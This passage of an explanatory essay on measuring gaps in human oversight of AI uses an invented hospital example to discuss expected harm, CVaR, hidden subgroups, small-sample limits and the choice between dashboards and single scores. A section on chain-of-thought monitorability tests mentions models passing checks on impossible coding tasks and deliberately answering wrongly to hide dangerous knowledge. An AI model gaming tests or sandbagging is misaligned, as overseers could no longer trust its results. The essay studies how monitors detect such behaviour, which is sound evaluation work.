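The 189 units of harm are a monthly average that the hospital would almost never see in a single month. With 1,000 cases a month, the expected number of uncaught dose errors is 0.16. If these errors arise independently, the chance of having none in a month is e^(−0.16), or about 85%. The harm in such a month averages 29 units, all from letters, bills and software. In the other 15% of months, it exceeds 1,000. A director who tried the AI for one month and added up the harm would therefore most likely conclude that the system was about six times safer than it is.

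An expected value should account for rare disasters, but an estimate of it can easily leave most of them out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives an illustrative estimate of an AI platform's yearly liability for copyright violations. It multiplies about 3 million queries by three small fractions and by damages of about $32,000, for a total of about $10,000. The damages figure is the midpoint of a distribution on a logarithmic scale, which can be far below the ordinary average. For instance, the logarithmic midpoint of $1,000 and $1 million is about $32,000, but their average is about $500,000. The calculation is meant to show only the order of magnitude, and even that could be wrong if a few violations are very expensive.

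A correct expected value can also be a poor guide for an organisation that could survive many small losses but not one large one. By the hospital's figures, a thousand bad letters do as much harm as one wrong dose, yet the hospital can apologise for the letters and send them again. Financial risk managers often report the worst outcomes separately for this reason.

One way to do so is value at risk, the loss that only a small share of outcomes exceed. If that share is 5%, the hospital's value at risk per uncaught error is 20, the harm from a software error, because dose errors make up only 4.2% of the errors that staff miss. *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020), a paper on engineering design, objects that value at risk does not reflect the size of the losses beyond it. For example, the hospital's figure would still be 20 if a wrong dose did a million units of harm.

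Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a formula for it by Rockafellar and Uryasev. If L is the loss and α is the share of cases that count as the worst, then

CVaR = the minimum over t of [t + (1/α) × average of max(L − t, 0)]

For the hospital, the minimum occurs when t equals the value at risk, 20. A dose error exceeds that by 980, and no other error exceeds it, so

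CVaR = 20 + (1/0.05) × 0.0417 × 980 ≈ 837

The mean harm per uncaught error is only about 49. We can check the 837 by ranking uncaught errors from worst to mildest. The worst 5% consist of all the dose errors, which are 4.17% of the total, and enough software errors to fill the remaining 0.83%. Their average harm is (4.17 × 1,000 + 0.83 × 20) / 5 ≈ 837. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) describes this weighted average, which Rockafellar and Uryasev proposed for discrete losses. Averaging every loss at or above the value at risk is simpler, but it would include all the software errors and give only 146.

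The result depends on the chosen share. It is 428 for the worst 10% of uncaught errors and 1,000 for the worst 1%. Calculating CVaR per error can also make oversight look worse when it has improved. If staff learned to catch every letter error and nothing else changed, the figure would rise from 837 to 1,000, because dose errors would make up more of the remaining errors.

Calculating it per month avoids this problem. With 1,000 cases a month, the worst 5% of months would average about 1,270 units of harm, if we hold the harm from letters, bills and software at its usual 29. Catching every letter error would lower this average slightly, and the assistance tool would raise it to about 1,330.

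### Uncertain harm and the choice of weights

The hospital's figure of 1,000 for a dose error is the least certain number in the calculation. If staff can agree only that a dose error is between 100 and 10,000 times as bad as a letter error, the expected harm per 1,000 cases ranges from 45 to 1,629. Uncertainty about how often staff miss dose errors matters much less. If the true miss rate is anywhere from 65% to 90%, as the trial suggested, the expected harm ranges from 159 to 209.

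A wide range of harm estimates can still be enough to make a decision. The assistance tool is worthwhile only if a dose error does less than about 206 units of harm, since the 0.02 extra dose errors would then do less harm than the 4.1 units the tool prevents on letters and bills. The director only needs to know whether the true figure is above 206, not whether it is 1,000 or 5,000. Similarly, doses are the most harmful domain as long as a dose error does more than 135 units of harm.

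Whoever sets the weights can also determine the decision. A manager who wanted the tool could argue that a typical dose error does 200 units of harm, which is within the agreed range, and the calculation would favour the tool. Publishing the weights doesn't prevent this, but it lets a pharmacist challenge the figure of 200. The hospital could also have people with no stake in the purchase set the weights before anyone sees the test results. It could then publish the value at which the decision would change.

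Some organisations avoid exact figures by using a risk matrix, a table that turns ratings for frequency and severity into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, notes that these tables are popular in fields from highway construction to counterterrorism, but that little research has tested whether they improve decisions.

The hospital example shows how a matrix can go wrong. Suppose a domain scores 1 for frequency if fewer than one error per 1,000 cases gets past the staff, and 2 if one to ten do. For severity, it scores 1 if an error does less than 10 units of harm, 2 for 10 to 99 units and 3 for 100 or more. Multiplying the scores gives:

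| Domain | Frequency score | Severity score | Priority | Uncaught harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Billing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Scheduling software | 2 | 2 | 4 | 21.6 |
| Drug doses | 1 | 3 | 3 | 160 |

The matrix ranks software above doses, even though doses do seven times as much harm, and it gives letters and billing the same rank. Adding the scores would tie software with doses, which is little better. Cox found that matrices can do worse than random guessing when rare risks are severe and common ones are mild, and the hospital's domains follow that pattern. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who studied the problem using data on tainted blood, still consider matrices useful for prompting discussion and for separating high risks from low ones. The hospital already has rough numbers for each factor, so it would gain nothing by replacing them with scores.

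### Harms without a common unit

The formula also assumes that one scale can cover every kind of harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used such a scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, when they asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks from AI. Its five levels of severity cover ten areas of harm. The top level, catastrophic, includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and damage to society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

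If the thresholds for deaths and money are equivalent, a death counts the same as a loss of $100,000. But at a lower level, called "substantial", 1 to 99 casualties are equivalent to losses of $1 million to $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty. The implied value of a life is therefore about ten times higher at the substantial level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that a lasting authoritarian takeover might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. They also warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across their reference point, a 10% probability of catastrophe.

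Anterola and colleagues measured harm from cyberattacks in dollars, but used casualties for biological attacks to avoid putting a disputed price on a life. They had too little evidence to estimate the number of biological attacks or the harm from each, so they didn't calculate an expected number of casualties.

The hospital could likewise use the same formula to calculate separate totals for injuries, financial losses and breaches of privacy. Each would be easier to defend than a merged total. The director would then have to compare three numbers, but that may be more honest than treating one injury as equal to a set number of privacy breaches when nobody really believes that number.

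### Factors that depend on each other

Multiplying an average miss rate by an average harm is correct only if miss rate and harm are unrelated within a domain. Suppose half of the AI's dose errors do 100 units of harm and the other half do 1,900, which still averages 1,000. If staff miss 90% of the serious errors and 70% of the mild ones, the overall miss rate is still 80%, but the expected harm from dosing is 178 instead of 160. If they miss 70% of the serious errors and 90% of the mild ones, the expected harm is 142. The second pattern may be more common, since the experts who reviewed an AI's scores for teaching videos caught larger errors more often. Testing staff separately on serious and mild errors would show which pattern holds at a particular hospital.

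The miss rate can also depend on how often the AI errs. Naito notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors, and that reviewers check less when they seldom find anything. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate in letters from 2% to 1%, but staff check less carefully and miss 25% of the errors instead of 10%. Uncaught letter errors would then rise from 1.4 to 1.75 per 1,000 cases, so the better model would do more harm.

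The same thing couldn't happen with doses. Staff already miss 80% of dose errors, so even if they stopped catching any, halving the AI's error rate would still cut the harm from 160 to 100. The danger is greatest in domains where people now catch nearly every error, so a hospital that changes its model should retest those domains too.

The formula takes the distribution of cases and errors as given, so it doesn't apply when an opponent can choose the domain.

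### Quantitative models of AI risk

Estimating the harm that criminals could do with AI requires multiplying uncertain factors in much the same way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps. Researchers choose a set of scenarios, break each into measurable factors and estimate those factors for a world without AI. They then pick indicators of AI capability, such as test scores, ask experts how each factor would change at a given score, and combine the answers.

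They prefer numbers to words such as "significantly" because numbers are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damages that doesn't happen, people can see that the model failed and look for the reason.

Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. The experts discuss their answers as a group and then revise them individually. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also describes a test of expert review. The researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, though the test involved only one reviewer. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert estimates of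 this kind for nuclear power plants.

In a companion study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack. For quantities such as the damage per attack, they used a distribution whose mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where m is the most likely value and a and b are the lowest and highest possible ones. If we apply this to the hospital's range for a dose error, with 1,000 as the most likely value, the mean is (100 + 4,000 + 10,000) / 6 = 2,350. The expected uncaught harm is then 405 per 1,000 cases, more than twice the 189 that the best guess alone gives. A director who asks only for best guesses will underestimate the harm whenever the high end of the range is much further away than the low end.

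The researchers combined the factors using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results. The range matters because errors in the factors compound. If each of four factors could plausibly be half or twice its best guess, the estimated product could be up to 16 times too high or too low. But if the factors are independent, their errors partly cancel, and the plausible range is closer to a factor of four in each direction.

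Assuming that factors are independent is convenient but often wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and finds that most current models assume independence with little justification. The number of possible correlations grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five factors to 45 among ten. The hospital's four domains have 16 factors in total, and so 120 pairs. Murray and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by asking experts for the chance that each step of an attack succeeds if the previous step did, and by drawing all the values in a simulation run from the same expert.

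The study shows how wide such estimates can be. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to give 50 estimates for one scenario, in which criminals use ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts.

On the ransomware scenario, which both the human experts and the language model assessed, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together in the risk model, these differences could make the two estimates of how much AI increased the total risk differ by more than a factor of ten. The experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities. The hospital should expect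 the same pattern, with reasonable agreement on miss rates and much less on harm.

In the distribution from the human experts, a small number of very bad outcomes pulled the mean above at least three quarters of the simulated results. Murray and colleagues think that modelling those outcomes separately would probably improve the estimates, because people find it hard to allow for extreme events when they estimate an average. They add that decision-makers might prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount.

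They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions for now, but defend publishing them because exact numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. One of their experts estimated a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value. Nobody could have noticed this if the expert had written only that AI would make a moderate difference.

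Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could add $67.9 billion a year to the expected harm from cyberattacks. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their result is proportional to that figure, so this uncertainty alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion.

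The result here also depends on the choice of weights. Anterola and colleagues set most of the other inputs themselves, including how the $500 billion divides among types of attack. About 73% of the added harm comes from simple attacks such as phishing, but they describe this share as a result of their modelling choices, not an independent finding. They also assumed that AI wouldn't help defenders. If AI-assisted defence prevented three quarters of the added harm from simple attacks, the total added harm would fall to $30.7 billion.

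They strongly claim only that public access adds more than $1 billion a year, a comparison that holds over the whole range. Whether access for vetted customers alone would stay below that level depends on the inputs. This is the same approach as asking whether a dose error does more than 206 units of harm, and probably the best use of such uncertain totals.

Published ranges can also be narrower than the real uncertainty. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts put the probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5% on average, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, if organisations and governments took no new measures. That interval describes how precisely the survey measured the panel's average opinion. It doesn't cover the possibility that the whole panel is wrong, and individual experts could disagree by far more than the interval's width.

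More data would help, but records of past harm are incomplete too. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe said that sources differ greatly in how much damage they report for the same kind of incident, and that organisations tend to publicise successes more than failures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats public incident records as a lower bound on the true harm. When measurements and indirect evidence are lacking, it recommends asking experts for a plausible range, and giving no estimate if the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom. The hospital's range for a dose error, from 100 to 10,000, is exactly at that limit.

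## Blind spots that come from how domains are chosen and tested

The average, the worst-domain measure and the expected uncaught harm are all calculated from the gap profile. If the profile leaves out a danger, every summary of the profile will leave it out too, however the domains are weighted.

### Domains that are too broad

The example hospital's staff miss 10% of the errors in letters. Suppose that 5% of all letter errors occur in letters telling patients how to take their medicines, and that staff miss 67% of these but only 7% of the rest. The overall miss rate is still

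0.95 × 7% + 0.05 × 67% = 10%

If an uncaught error in a medicine letter also does 100 units of harm, not the 1 unit the hospital assumed for every letter, then uncaught errors in letters would do about 48 units of harm per 1,000 cases instead of 1.4. That is more than the scheduling software does and second only to drug doses, but the profile would look the same.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in AI models that read medical scans. Hidden stratification means that a category contains unlabelled subsets, so a model can do badly on one of them while its overall score stays high. One model in the study was built to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Given one X-ray with a collapsed lung and one without, it scored the one with the collapsed lung higher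 87% of the time. The figure was 94% for collapsed lungs already treated with a chest drain and 77% for those without a drain. The model had probably learned to recognise the drain. Treated cases made up 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set, but the untreated cases are the life-threatening ones. Another model missed 1.9% of hip fractures overall and 10% of the subtle ones.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compared average accuracy with worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

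| Task | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling water birds from land birds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Telling blond from dark hair | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 82.5% | 65.7% |

In the bird photographs used for training, water birds usually appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 pictures showed one on land. A model could therefore do well on average by relying on the background. Training models to do as well as possible on the group they handled worst, and stopping the training early, raised worst-group accuracy to between 78% and 88%, while average accuracy fell by only a few points. But the method works only for groups that someone has defined beforehand.

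Those models are old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to sort medical images into 15 groups by their visual features and the model's predictions. Accuracy was below 60% in some groups of chest X-rays and around 90% in most. Sorting the same images by recorded details such as age and sex revealed no group with accuracy that low. Among skin images, accuracy was 5% in one group of 721 harmless lesions and 17 cancers, so the model must have called nearly all the harmless lesions malignant. The method may explain part of this contrast, because sorting by prediction tends to group a model's false alarms together.

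An AI overseer can also have a weakness in one domain that an overall test misses. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), an AI judge passed an overall test on 485 comparisons of answers. But on the comparisons about following precise instructions, it preferred the answer marked as better in only 58 of 154 judgements and expressed no preference in 91.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden subsets. Experts can list them in advance, but may not think of the one that matters. A reviewer can read the errors and look for a pattern, which is how a radiologist noticed the chest drains, though rare patterns are easy to overlook. An algorithm can group similar cases, but someone has to work out what the cases in each group have in common. In the team's trial, a simple algorithm largely separated X-rays with drains from those without, but it failed on X-rays of limbs.

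The hospital could start by reading the errors that staff missed. Medicine letters account for a twentieth of all letter errors but a third of the missed ones, so a reviewer might well notice them.

### The cost of narrower domains

Dividing every domain as finely as possible would leave too few tests in each part. If the hospital planted 200 dose errors and sorted them by five yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient is a child, it would have 32 groups with about 6 errors each. One more missed error would raise a group's measured miss rate by about 16 percentage points.

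*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared how well two models predicted deaths in different groups of intensive-care patients. It scored each group by the difference between the models and by how often its patients died. Although the test data included 50,650 patients, only 57 of the 156 groups were large enough for a reliable result. They included 75% of the groups defined by one feature, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. The highest score belonged to heart patients aged 80 or over, a group too small for a reliable result. Rankings of the groups from two separate parts of the data were almost unrelated.

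Narrower groups also tend to make the measured differences larger. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) compared how often a model's prediction ranges were right in different groups. The gap between groups was 0.027 with three education groups, 0.050 with four racial groups and 0.135 with the 12 combinations. The paper attributes the smaller gaps to broad groups mixing people who differ. Noise may add to the increase, since the largest of many measured gaps tends to be an overestimate.

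A hospital therefore needs a specific reason to split a domain, such as a cluster of missed errors or a subset where mistakes would do unusual harm. It also needs enough new tests to measure each part.

### Domains nobody has tested

Suppose the hospital's doctors start using the AI to summarise patients' records, and nobody tests how well they catch its mistakes. The profile now has a blank for summaries. If a spreadsheet treats the blank as zero, the equal-weight average falls from 35% to 28%, and oversight seems to have improved even though the only change is an untested use. If it skips the blank, the average stays at 35%. The true miss rate for summaries could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the hospital knows only that the average is between 28% and 48% and the worst-domain measure is between 80% and 100%.

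A test can also turn up problems that its scoring categories don't cover. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. An AI judge scored the agent's conversations for understanding the customer's intent, matching the brand's voice and personalising the service. People who read the conversations found 30 recurring problems, 15 of which fell outside the judge's categories. They included losing track of the order, placing it without proper confirmation and mishandling allergies.

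The judge did flag many of these problems. In one set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty confirmations or orders, but 113 of them were under brand voice. A separate automatic gate determined whether a conversation had failed, without using the judge's scores. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, but people found 23 distinct defects.

Statistics offers some help with failures that nobody has seen yet. The classic estimate, known as Good-Turing, is

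chance that the next case shows a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once / cases tested

If 500 test cases revealed six kinds of failure that each occurred only once, the classic estimate of the chance that the next case would reveal a new kind is about 1.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that developers can check after every test. The limit stays valid even if they stop testing as soon as it is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than limits based on the classic estimate.

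The basic method assumes that test cases come from the same mix as real use, though an extension allows for known differences. It also assumes that someone can recognise each failure, and it does not estimate how much harm a new kind of failure would do. The hospital would learn nothing about record summaries from tests on letters, bills, software and doses.

### Too few tests

Suppose the hospital plants 30 errors in bills and staff catch all of them. The measured miss rate is zero, but the true rate could be almost 10%. If the true miss rate is m and staff catch or miss each error independently, the chance that they catch all N errors is (1 − m)^N. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence:

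upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

| Planted errors, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The limit is roughly 3/N, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty successes are too few to rule out a miss rate near 10%, but they don't show that such a rate is likely. If staff had missed one of the 30 errors, the limit would be about 15%.

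The number of tests needed depends on how much harm a missed error can do. Even if staff caught all 30 errors in a test on drug doses, the true miss rate could still be 9.5%, which would allow 19 units of harm per 1,000 cases. That is nearly as much harm as the scheduling software causes with a miss rate of 30%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose an AI gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts. This result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate of harmful answers is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the test is nearly useless for rare failures, though it is informative about common ones. Kaur argues that no practical number of ordinary test prompts is enough for the rarest harms, and that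 developers need other evidence.

Small tests can support a strong conclusion when the result is bad. The coffee brand's gate caught none of 23 defects, so by the rule of three it probably catches no more than about 13% of such defects.

The upper limit is too low if the tests resemble one another. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same formula for false alarms about AI-written text, warns that documents by the same author may not be independent. Suppose the hospital's 30 planted errors were really ten errors in three versions each, and staff always caught or missed all three versions together. The test would then have only ten independent results, and the upper limit would be 26%.

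The limits also have to be wider if the hospital wants all of them to hold at once. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends setting a separate limit for each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount or currency, and dividing the 5% chance of error among those limits. With four domains and an equal share for each, 30 catches out of 30 would give a limit of 13.6% in every domain.

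### Tests that measure something else

Some developers use one AI model to monitor another by reading its written reasoning. In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced a large set of tests for this kind of oversight. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company's summary of the work, counts 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. The tests are of three kinds:

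- In intervention tests, researchers change a prompt, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the model's answer.
- In process tests, the model solves a mathematics or physics problem that has only a few known solutions. The monitor has to find signs of one of them in the reasoning.
- In outcome-property tests, the result shows whether the model misbehaved, for instance by passing the checks on a programming task that was meant to be impossible. The monitor has to predict this.

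The score, which Xiong and colleagues used, is the detection rate (the share of problems caught) multiplied by the correct-clearance rate (the share of other cases cleared). Guessing by tossing a coin scores 0.25. A monitor that catches 90% of problems and correctly clears 50% of the other cases scores 0.45, and so does one that catches 50% and clears 90%. Readers can't recover the miss rate from the score, because it is 10% for the first monitor and 50% for the second.

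The score also means something different in process tests. A model can follow a valid method and still get the wrong answer through an arithmetic slip, so Guan and colleagues had no reliable set of cases for the monitor to clear, and they set the correct-clearance rate to 1. As a result, a monitor that always reported a known solution would get a perfect score. They used handmade examples to check that their monitor didn't do this.

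Critics who tried the published tests in 2026 objected that only the outcome-property tests measure whether a monitor detects harmful actions. A monitor might be good at noticing that a hint influenced a physics answer and still miss sabotage. The objection is slightly too strong, because one of the intervention tests involves models that deliberately give wrong answers to hide dangerous knowledge. Guan and colleagues hope that tests on harmless behaviour also indicate how well monitors would detect misbehaviour, and they found correlations that give this some support. In its summary, OpenAI calls whether they do an open question and says many other properties remain untested.

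Intervention tests can also run short of usable questions, because researchers discard any question where the hint doesn't change the model's answer. When the critics tried three models on sets of mathematics and science questions, on average between 3% and 24% of the questions in a set were usable. The usable questions differed between models, so a difference in scores might reflect the questions rather than the models.

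In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released part of the suite with a stricter filter. They divide a model's answers to each question into two parts, using one to decide whether the hint had an effect and the other to calculate the score. This prevents the same chance result from both selecting a question and inflating its score. They report no score when fewer than 10% of the questions are usable.

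This filter removed a false sign that monitors got worse at detecting deliberate wrong answers as a model's training went on. The model was giving few such answers by then, so the score under the earlier method came mostly from noise. The new filter leaves those later results blank.

Another measurement is missing from *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), which compares two language models on the published tests. DiffusionGemma did not misbehave on the only public outcome-property dataset, so that test couldn't show whether the monitor would have caught misbehaviour. The paper concludes that the two models are similarly easy to monitor, but that conclusion rests on the other two kinds of test.

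### Overseers who depend on a tool

A miss rate measured while staff use an assistance tool reflects the performance of the staff and the tool together. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models what happens when an organisation's automated checker stops working after a long period of reliable service. In the model, the organisation weighs the cost of keeping its staff in practice against the harm from missed errors. The table gives simulated results at a 5% false-alarm rate.

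| Automated checker | Errors caught with the checker | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

The calculation uses d′, which measures how well someone can tell bad work from good. If the staff and the checker provide independent evidence, the squares of their d′ values add. With the intermediate checker, general knowledge contributes 0.25, specialist skill 2.46 and the checker 6.25. The total is 8.96, so d′ is about 2.99 and the organisation catches 91.1% of errors. Without the checker, the total is 2.71, d′ is about 1.65 and the organisation catches 50.0%.

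The organisation with the best checker stops paying for routine practice because its staff's skill adds little while the checker works. As a result, it does worst without the checker. Stopping practice can still be reasonable if failures are rare and do little damage. In the model, the better checker reduces the total expected cost even though it leaves the organisation less prepared. The staff also regain their skill once they start practising again, and after ten periods the best and worst organisations are only 6 percentage points apart.

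These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't measure any real workplace. The closest evidence Gan and Gan cite is an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The doctors may have lost skill, but changes in their patients or their effort could also explain the fall.

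The hospital should therefore measure miss rates with and without its tool, and repeat the unaided test after staff have used the tool for some time. Before the hospital bought the tool, staff missed 10% of letter errors. If the tool broke down a year later, they might miss more.

### What planted errors can and cannot fix

Testers can fill many of these gaps by planting known errors in work they have otherwise verified and counting how many the staff catch. Software engineers have tested their checks this way since at least the 1970s. The hospital can plant 40 dose errors instead of waiting for them to occur in real work. It can also plant errors in record summaries before doctors rely on them, and add more medicine letters than would turn up by chance.

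Gan and Gan recommend testing staff on new cases, with and without the checker, and including enough correct work to measure false alarms. With 100 errors and 100 correct cases, the standard error of d′ in their intermediate example is about 0.25. Adding 300 correct cases reduces it to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the low false-alarm rate. They also suggest testing the checker alone on new cases from current work. A drop in its score would show that it had begun to fail on changed work, even if it still seemed to be working normally.

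Staff should see the same information in the test as in ordinary work. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) warns that an AI judge misses defects when it cannot see the evidence for them. If testers gave staff a patient's full kidney results, which the prescribing screen normally leaves out, the test would overstate how many dangerous doses they catch. The hospital also has to keep planted errors from reaching patients. At a miss rate of 80%, staff would approve 32 of 40 wrong doses, so the test needs simulated records or a reliable way to stop every planted dose.

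A test with planted errors measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. The experts who reviewed an AI's scores for teaching videos caught large planted errors more often than small ones, so a test full of tenfold overdoses would make pharmacists look better than they are at catching doses that are only slightly too high. Planting errors also can't show how often the AI makes each kind of mistake. To find that out, the hospital needs to check a random sample of the AI's real work more thoroughly than its staff normally have time to.

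## Using the profile to decide on deployment

Even with an accurate gap profile, the hospital director has to decide what the AI may do. The director can merge the four miss rates into one number and compare it with a limit, or judge the rates side by side.

### Whether to merge the gaps at all

Economists have long argued over the same choice for national statistics. In 2009, a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi reported on how to measure a country's progress without relying on gross domestic product. They compared merging unlike measures to a car gauge that adds the speed to the fuel left in the tank. A driver who sees a reading of 90 can't tell whether to slow down or refuel. In a follow-up published by the OECD, the chairs of a later expert group concluded that no single metric will ever measure a country's health well, and they recommended a dashboard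 of separate indicators. According to the OECD publication, the dashboard has to be small enough to understand but large enough to cover what matters.

A gap profile is a dashboard of this kind, and its main advantage is that it shows where to act. A director who sees that staff miss 80% of dose errors knows to train the pharmacists or keep the AI away from doses, but couldn't tell this from an average of 35% across domains. The OECD handbook on composite indicators warns that a merged score can disguise serious failings and make the right remedy harder to find.

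The main argument for a single number is that the director has to say yes or no. Someone must weigh the gaps to do that, and if nobody publishes the weights, the director will apply private ones. Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, argues that a dashboard alone leaves decision-makers to construct the summary themselves. Consistent decisions imply a ranking of the possible results, which a numerical formula can represent.

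In the hospital example, a director who looks only at the profile, without a formula, could make inconsistent decisions. Suppose the director accepts the assistance tool. By the earlier calculation, this makes sense only if a wrong dose does less than 206 times the harm of a bad letter. The director then turns down a second tool that helps just as much with letters and bills but raises missed dose errors by 5 points instead of 10. That makes sense only if a wrong dose does more than 412 times the harm of a bad letter. If the tools are otherwise alike, no harm ratio can justify both decisions.

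Fleurbaey's argument is a convincing case for stating a rule, but the rule doesn't have to be an average. A director who never approves a system when staff miss most of its dose errors is consistent, and under that rule no improvement in letters can make up for the missed dose errors.

Fleurbaey would also keep the dashboard. When a score falls, people want to know why, so the components need as much prominence as the total. He would choose the total first and derive the components from it, because people who start with a list of domains tend to end up with arbitrary weights. The hospital's expected uncaught harm fits this advice because it can be split into the harm from each domain.

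People who disagree about values may also need more than one total. Fleurbaey proposes a separate indicator, with its own dashboard, for each reasonable view of a good society. The hospital could similarly publish one total using the harm weights patients' representatives prefer and another using the weights its doctors prefer. If both totals lead to the same decision, the two groups don't have to settle their disagreement first.

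### When one option dominates another

Sometimes the director can choose without any weights. An option dominates another if it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. If xⱼ is the gap in domain j, option A dominates option B when

xⱼ(A) ≤ xⱼ(B) for every j, and xⱼ(A) < xⱼ(B) for at least one j

Any weighted average with positive weights will then favour A, and the worst-domain measure can't be higher for A than for B.

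The assistance tool makes dose checking worse, so using it everywhere doesn't dominate working without it. Based on the profile, another option is to use the tool only for letters and bills.

| Miss rate (all figures invented) | No tool | Tool everywhere | Tool for letters and bills only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Billing | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Scheduling software | 30% | 30% | 30% |
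| Drug doses | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| **Uncaught harm per 1,000 cases** | 189 | 205 | 185 |

The third option dominates the other two, so the director no longer needs to know exactly how harmful a wrong dose is. A director who compared only the averages for the first two options might never have thought of the third.

This comparison works because the AI and its workload are the same in all three columns. If the director were comparing two AI systems, one could have lower miss rates and still do more harm because it made more errors. In that case, the director should compare uncaught errors per case in each domain and check that the better option doesn't cause many more false alarms.

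Dominance rarely settles a choice when there are many domains. If two options are equally likely to have the smaller gap in each of four domains, independently of the others, the chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (½)⁴, or 1 in 8. With ten domains, it is about 1 in 500. Dominance is more common when gaps are correlated across domains, but even then it isn't reliable. Neither Sonnet nor Gemini dominated the other in the earlier comparison with people.

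A dominant option may still be unacceptable. Using the tool only for letters and bills is the best of the three options, but staff would still miss 80% of dose errors, so the director needs a rule for deciding what is good enough.

### Compensatory and conjunctive rules

Examiners who license doctors face a similar decision. Many use a practical exam called an OSCE (objective structured clinical examination), in which candidates complete a different task at each of a series of stations. The examiners can use a compensatory rule, which adds up the marks from all the stations so that strong performances make up for weak ones. They can also use a conjunctive rule, which requires candidates to meet more than one standard separately, for example by passing every part of the exam.

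For the hospital, a compensatory rule would approve the system if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ T

where T is the highest acceptable total. A conjunctive rule with a floor in every domain would approve it if

xⱼ ≤ Fⱼ for every j

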